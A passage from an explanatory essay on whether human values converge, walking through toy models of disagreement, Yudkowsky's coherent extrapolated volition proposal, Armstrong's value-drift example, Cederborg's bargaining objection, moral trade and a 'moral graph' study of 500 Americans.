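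A simple model shows why the size of the stakes matters. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that making everyone safe, healthy and well fed is worth 100. Any remaining resources can go to new adventures, which Ana wants, or to unchanging bliss, which Ben wants. Each spare unit is worth 1 to the person who likes how it is used and 0 to the other. Ben is in charge, and he meets those needs first, then spends the rest on bliss.

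| Spare units | Best future for Ana | Ben's future, as Ana values it | Share of her best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 99% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Ana and Ben have the same disagreement in every row. If few resources are left over, Ana sees little difference between Ben's future and her own, but if vast resources are left over, she thinks he has wasted nearly all of them, even though nobody is hungry or in danger.

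MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. By Ana's standards, Ben's future is near-best in the first row, barely mostly-great in the second, and neither in the third. So informed people could agree about nearly everything that matters today and still agree on too little to reach a mostly-great future. MacAskill expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve only about 5% to 10% of its potential value.

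The result in the third row depends on Ana wanting adventures without limit. If their total value to her could never exceed 20, her best possible future would be worth 120 to her. Ben's best future would always give her at least 83% of that, so she would have much less reason to worry about who was in charge.

This result also depends on Ben caring only about his own ideal. One reader who replied to Carlsmith thought the best hope was that people's values refer to one another. If part of what Ben wants is for Ana to have what she wants, more power won't make their goals diverge as much. If he therefore gives half of the 10,000 spare units to her adventures, his future is worth 5,100 to her, about 50% of what her best future is worth. The same reader admitted it was not obvious that people would keep this concern for others after reflection. Ben could also come to think he was helping Ana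 by giving her bliss instead.

Another reader imagined a world in which everybody wants tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. They would all be happy with a machine that fed everyone, so people can support the same plan without sharing an aim. That kind of agreement may be enough for Ana's purposes, but it is closer to a bargain than to a convergence of values.

A third reader suspected that people differ more in their theories than in the instincts they use those theories to justify. If so, someone who rebuilt their values from feelings might be less likely to fill a galaxy with rats than someone who kept a theory. But feelings that evolved in small groups give Ana little guidance about galaxies. She would probably need a general principle to decide what to do with a galaxy, and Ben might choose a different principle.

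Carlsmith thinks many people would use great power far better than a paperclip machine would, and would make the future a nice place to live. He points out that if every small difference in values were fatal, Ana could not even trust herself tomorrow, since a documentary or indigestion tonight might slightly change her values. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual kinds of small difference. Removing boredom altogether is a much bigger change than caring a little less about variety.

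Suppose we change the model's numbers so that each unit of adventure is worth 1.1 to Ana and each unit of bliss is worth 1, while Ben's values are reversed. He still spends all 10,000 spare units on bliss. Ana's best future is now worth 11,100 to her, and Ben's is worth 10,100 to her, or 91% as much. She loses very little even though they chose completely different futures. So vast resources turn a disagreement into a disaster only when one person sees almost no value in what the other would do with them. Yudkowsky seems to feel that way about endless repetition. Ana recoils from the chair too, but she might still think a galaxy of blissful people was much better than an empty one.

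## Proposals that rely on idealised preferences, and what they do about disagreement

If Ben would fill a galaxy with bliss and Ana would fill it with adventures, it matters a great deal who decides. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to avoid giving either of them the decision by having a powerful AI act only on what people's idealised wishes have in common. Yudkowsky (2004) recognised in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that these wishes might have very little in common, and much of the paper is about what the AI should do in that case.

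### The diamond in the other box

Yudkowsky begins with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but in a sense he also wants B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. In the same way, Ana decided to pay £20 a month to her charity, but her volition was to help children see.

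Fred is harder to help when the question is bigger. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know what code he would like a powerful AI to run. He would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different code. But we can already tell that he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip. We may be able to predict some of what an educated Fred would want to prevent, even if we can't predict what he would want to build.

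Yudkowsky does not recommend that people treat their friends like this. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should leave it there, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to interfere.

### Four improvements

CEV imagines people under four improved conditions.

| If we... | What changes | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
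| "knew more" | Our beliefs | Fred asks for box B |
| "thought faster" | The amount and quality of our thinking | After another week, you see how to reach a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Our character | Fred no longer wants to murder Steve |
| "had grown up farther together" | Our influence on one another | Nobody reaches their decisions alone in a padded cell |

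The first two conditions are close to value reconstruction, which also gives people true beliefs and time to think. The third goes beyond value reconstruction. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. The AI would therefore work out what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and find that he would be horrified by his earlier plan.

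Value reconstruction might also save Steve, since Fred could learn about his hatred and decide not to act on it. But he would still have the hatred, which could keep affecting what he wanted. CEV is based on what he would want without it. In the notation used earlier, reconstruction gives R(E, B*), while CEV first replaces E with E′, the feelings a person would like to have. Yudkowsky calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane", and he wants the AI to follow both.

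This does not guarantee kindness. Ana wishes she were less envious, so her E′ contains less envy, but a soldier who was ashamed of his pity might have an E′ with less pity. Yudkowsky thinks most people want to be better in the ordinary sense, though he admits that his intuition about this is worthless as evidence. If Ana's and Ben's values did match under CEV, the reason might be that they admired the same sort of person, so the match would not show that the feelings they started with led to the same values.

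The fourth condition lets people learn from each other, which might bring their views closer together but might also make the result depend on who spoke first. Yudkowsky hopes to capture the social influences that make people nicer, and suggests that CEV may leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trashy television. Choosing which influences to leave out is a value judgement. Yudkowsky would base that choice on people's own wishes, so that a desire counts only if the person would want it to count. People's present attitudes therefore help to shape the process that is meant to improve them. Yudkowsky accepts this because the extrapolation can only start from people as they are now.

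### Spread, muddle and distance

The AI also needs to know how far to trust its predictions. Yudkowsky proposes three measures, which he describes as ad hoc.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The AI can predict only a range of answers | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict each other | You won't want a banana if you get one, but will complain if you don't |
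| Distance | The wish would be hard to explain to the present person | You would agree at once, or only after a long education, or would find it incomprehensible |

Ana's wish to stop paying the charity is a short distance away, since she would agree with it as soon as she saw the accounts. If a million years of reflection would lead her to give up her special love for her brother, that change is at least a medium distance away. The vastly enlarged Ana who cares about an arrangement of prime numbers is a long distance away.

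Wishes cohere when many people clearly and strongly want the same thing and few people strongly object. This is different from a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but we can make up a simple one by multiplying the number of people by the strength and clarity of their wishes. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 would mildly like everyone to speak one language, for reasons that conflict, while 10 would hate it and the rest don't care:

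For: 60 × 2 × 0.2 = 24

Against: 10 × 5 × 0.9 = 45.

The AI would leave languages alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, applies the same idea to animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

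The rule requires the AI to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and it is unclear how it could do this fairly. If intensity counts for a lot, a small group that intensely wants to hurt people could have as much influence as one that intensely wants to protect animals.

### Preventing an outcome and bringing one about

Suppose the AI studies 100 people and finds that 98 of them would clearly and strongly want nobody to turn the Earth into paperclips, while the other two don't mind. These wishes agree, so the AI acts on them. It then studies what the same people would want done with distant galaxies, and finds that 45 would want adventures there, 40 would want unchanging bliss, and 15 would want the galaxies left as they are. Everyone's wishes are again clear and strong, but they conflict, so the AI shouldn't choose among them.

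Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If there are 1,000 possible futures, ruling out one leaves 999, but steering people into one rules out the other 999. An AI that has misunderstood what people want therefore does much less damage by wrongly ruling out one future than by steering people into the wrong one.

Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should be more willing to act on the wishes of our distant future selves when this means preventing something than when it means starting something. He imagines an 80% probability that those future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't make people fill their lives with cheesecake on this basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying all existing cheesecake.

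This works only if the AI prevents something narrow. A ban on changing human nature would count as prevention, but it would also close off most of the futures that Ana and Ben are arguing about. So the amount of agreement needed should depend on how much of the future the AI would close off, and whether an action counts as prevention is only a rough guide to that.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided they should not be permanent, and he left the change visible in the paper. He thought that always requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. CEV was meant to be an "initial dynamic", a starting process that works out what people would want to replace it with. A strong enough agreement could therefore change everything, including any protections for minorities.

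### When people's wishes do not agree

The 2004 paper allows that humanity may not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely instead of forcing an answer.

Arbital distinguishes this from partial failure. If people coherently want not to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that agree, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. He did not mean it as a prediction that their wishes would agree.

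Arbital says that if the AI found no agreement anywhere, we should suspect the method, because there must be some way to help a large group of people, even if only by giving the hungry ones a pizza they like. This is reasonable, since a method that couldn't detect a widespread wish to go on living would probably be flawed. But anyone who rejects every method that finds disagreement will eventually reach one that finds agreement. Arbital warns that if a definition passed after a dozen attempts, it would probably be the first one whose flaws were all hidden. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three tries.

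Arbital also considers someone whose preferences among three pizza toppings go in a circle, like Ana's preferences about holidays. The AI could see what they choose when all three are on offer, or let them choose for themselves and only make sure that nothing is poisonous. It could likewise check that Ana's plane is safe without knowing which holiday she should take.

Pizza is an easy case because Ana's topping makes no difference to Ben's dinner. Galaxies are harder because if the AI leaves them alone, whoever gets there first will decide what happens to them, so doing nothing also favours somebody. Yudkowsky mostly wanted CEV to provide emergency help and some time for humanity to grow up. That would give Ana and Ben longer to settle their disagreement, but they would still have to settle it.

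Another possibility is to give each person a world of their own, with adventures in Ana's and bliss in Ben's. Yudkowsky thought people might end up choosing this, but he opposed starting with it. The programmers would have to write the rules for how the worlds affect each other, and with no collective process left, nobody could correct their mistakes. Infants are another difficulty, because a six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human. An AI that followed only the infant's extrapolated wishes might turn the child into something very strange.

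### Selfish and hateful wishes

In the paper's question-and-answer section, Yudkowsky explains why he expects some agreement even in a world full of hatred. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes conflicted. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other.

Suppose 40 people out of 100 want to harm Protestants, 40 want to harm Catholics, and 20 wish everyone well. A plan to harm either group fails by 60 to 40, even though 80 people want to harm someone. Now suppose 90 people hate the same 10. Their hatred adds up just as shared love would, and a plan to harm the 10 passes by 90 to 10. The 10 might still be safe if the AI weighted preferences by strength, because people usually want to avoid torment much more than others want to inflict it. If each of the 10 wants to avoid harm ten times as strongly as each of the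 90 wants to inflict it, the weighted total is 100 to 90 against the plan.

Victims who have no say in the process can't use it to protect themselves. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to be nice. The other 80% would look after themselves, but they might agree to let anyone with a computer create innocent artificial minds and torture them. This rule would not harm the people who voted for it, and the minds would not exist at the time of the vote. He calls this "a real possibility".

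A correspondent, Christian Rovner, said that this made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that every way he could see to remove the discomfort amounted to taking over the world. He refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, predicting that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also reasoned that he would not want terrorists who were building a powerful AI, and who sincerely wanted not to ruin the future, to write in their own morality, so he shouldn't write in his. At most, he would allow a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but could not change anything.

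This is a strong argument against programming in a whole moral code, but a weaker one against a single ban on torture, because the programmers have already made large choices on everyone's behalf. They decided, for example, whose wishes count and that people's hopes of becoming better should count too. Yudkowsky admits that such choices could make a huge difference.

Arbital later suggested a more elaborate safeguard, for a case in which 90% of people turn out to be selfish:

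1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone alive.
2. It works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if that person had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

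The second attempt would probably produce something kinder, because it removes what is unkind. Sally similarly left psychopaths out of her prediction about abortion, but this attempt might leave out 90% of humanity. The safeguard might be worth having, but any agreement it produced would be weak evidence that people in general converge on kindness.

Arbital would include everyone now alive, and leave out animals and the dead unless the living would want to add them. This boundary is meant to be easy for people to accept, but those who disagree about values can also disagree about who should have a say in settling them. One doubtful commenter pointed out that a rich person might want votes to follow present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who ever lived.

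### Armstrong's seven steps

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong distrusts the extrapolation even when it involves only one person. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines what might happen to himself:

1. He wants to care more about other people.
2. Now perfectly impartial between humans, he starts to care more about animals.
3. He can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature.
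4. Sentience has no clear boundary, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Life has no clear boundary either, so he includes everything worthwhile, such as art.
6. He decides that there is beauty in everything, and values everything.
7. It upsets him that living things destroy each other and damage valuable rocks, so he sets out to end all life and keep whatever remains unchanged for ever.

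Each version of Armstrong willingly becomes the next, but the first would be appalled by the seventh. Armstrong says only that this could happen, and that if it did, he would want his original values to win. He isn't persuaded by the fact that the seventh set of values grew out of the first, because torture could also make him accept any values.

Several readers replied that the steps are badly reasoned. They argued that a blurred line between living and non-living things does not make a rock as valuable as a dog, and that a mind that became more intelligent at each step should notice this. Armstrong invited one critic to substitute a different example, since other examples could be more persuasive at each step and end somewhere just as bad.

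Lukas Gloor offered a better reply. He imagined a white man in the 18th century who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. Rights for women seem absurd to this man only because he hasn't understood the reasons for them. So the first Armstrong's horror doesn't prove that the last one is wrong, and a person who can veto every surprising conclusion might never improve.

Another reader considered letting the original person block any change whose consequences they disliked, but pointed out that a committed racist would then never stop being racist. This reader suggested, as a compromise, letting a person's values move only two or three steps at first. Someone else suggested letting the first and last versions of Armstrong argue, while banning anything either would regard as brainwashing. Moorhouse and MacAskill, citing Carlsmith, expect many people to find their idealised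 selves undesirably alien, so the first Armstrong might well remain unconvinced.

Yudkowsky commented under Armstrong's post that he would show the AI the seven steps as an example of how CEV should not work. But he imagined the AI asking which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule it broke. Another reader continued the joke by having the programmer, who isn't clever enough to answer, ask the AI to make him cleverer. The AI then asks for a general rule to determine which improvements are safe.

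A more promising reply is to require that the wishes extrapolated from one person agree with each other, as well as with other people's. The AI would extrapolate Armstrong in many reasonable ways and act only on what nearly all the results had in common. One reader worried that a hundred heartwarming stories might make them care more about others, and a hundred stories of people mistreating each other might make them care less. Under this rule, the AI would try both sets of stories and keep only the wishes that remained in both cases. The wish to end involuntary death might remain, while a plan to protect rocks from animals probably would not.

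That would make the result safer but more conservative. If only a few routes led the 18th-century man to accept equal rights for women, the AI would discard that conclusion as well as the one about rocks.

### How one per cent could win

Some versions of CEV would settle the remaining disagreements by bargaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a model of this kind for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory negotiate in an imaginary parliament, and they must do so as if chance would decide the vote and even a small group might get everything it wants. This encourages the majority to compromise with minorities.

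Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a serious flaw in using this model for CEV. He imagined a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and sincerely want heretics to suffer as much as possible. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and everybody else agrees on what a good future would be. For an ordinary person, that future is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and the fanatics' hell is worth −100. If the negotiations fail and a random delegate becomes dictator, the ordinary person can expect

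(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01.

That is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to give the fanatics all the resources in exchange for a promise not to build hell. If the fanatics were 2% of the population, the figure would be

(0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × −100) = −1.02,

and ordinary people would even accept a future that was somewhat bad for them.

The fanatics really want the hell, so a rule against making threats would not stop them. Yudkowsky agreed in a 2023 note on Arbital that the objection was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

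Changing the starting point is not simple. Cederborg points out that if the parliament simply took a vote, a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. He suggests giving each person some control over wishes about them. The AI would ignore Ben's wishes about Ana unless they showed concern for her well-being or she approved of them. The fanatics' wish to torment her would then have no influence from the start, so she would not have to make concessions to stop them.

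A fanatic might say he wants to torment Ana for the good of her soul. If torment does nothing for souls, correcting his beliefs should remove that reason. Minds that don't exist yet are harder to protect, because they can't approve or refuse. Cederborg presents this kind of control as necessary for a safe design, but not sufficient.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Perhaps people don't need to want the same future if they can make good enough deals. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a rich man who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because he cares about them much more than their owners do.

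People can also trade for moral reasons. Suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, most people might be content to make the Milky Way pleasant in familiar ways, while a minority of utilitarians might want as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the utilitarians got every other galaxy within reach, both groups would have nearly all they wanted.

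Ana and Ben both want to use all 10,000 spare units, so they can't make that deal. An equal split would give each of them 5,000, but they might do better with a mixture. Suppose people could have new adventures while feeling constant bliss, and that each unit of this was worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.9 to Ben. Then each would get

10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000.

But Ana may think an adventure without fear or disappointment is hardly an adventure. If the mixture is worth only 0.4 per unit to her, she gets 4,000 from it and would rather divide the units.

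Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could produce enormous gains, but much smaller ones when both sides want more without limit and no mixture of what they want satisfies both. People with similar values can then be worse trading partners than people with very different ones. Two believers who want people to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. So making people's values more similar, but not identical, would not always make it easier for them to share the universe.

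Trade might help the artificial minds that Yudkowsky worried about. If 20% of people cared about them, that minority could offer the others resources to treat them well, and the others might agree if being cruel was not very important to them. But trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone with no interest in hurting animals could threaten to hurt them to get resources from someone who loved them. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness.

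The outcome also depends on what each side can do if there is no deal, as it did with the fanatics. If Ben already controls nearly all the galaxies, Ana has little to bargain with, and a person with all the power doesn't need to trade.

### Asking people which values are wiser

CEV and moral trade between galaxies are thought experiments so far, but researchers have tried a more modest method on real people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) worked with a representative sample of 500 Americans to find values that could guide an AI's answers to three divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do.

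To get past slogans such as "pro-choice", a chatbot interviewed the participants about what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. One person might value helping the girl decide without imposing an agenda on her, and another might value helping her find people with more experience of life. The researchers excluded instrumental considerations. If you were choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, they would count intimacy as one of your values, but not whether the restaurant is open.

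Participants then compared pairs of values and said which was wiser in that situation. The study's definition is that a person considers one value wiser than another if they no longer need the second once they have learned to choose by the first. For example, the first might express what was really important about the second or balance it against something else. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", a network in which each link leads from a value to a wiser one.

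Suppose Ana at first favours the girl's freedom to decide, and Ben favours advice from her elders. Someone else proposes helping the girl find experienced people who will respect whatever she decides. Ana and Ben might both think this is wiser than their original values. In a simple vote between those values, one of them would have lost.

Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had identified them as experts beforehand.

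This is good evidence that people can accept a shared result without getting their own way, but weaker evidence that their values converge. Someone can think an election was fair and still wish the other side had lost. The participants also kept their factual beliefs, including false ones. And they were deciding how a chatbot should give advice, which is much easier to be generous about than the permanent use of a galaxy.

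The definition of "wiser" also has one of CEV's weaknesses. After the year at sea that turns kind people into contented egoists, a sailor might say that he no longer needs kindness because he has understood what was really important about it. Klingefjord and colleagues can ask other people whether they agree with him, and most who stayed on land would probably say no. But if everyone had made the voyage, the graph might rank egoism as the wiser value.
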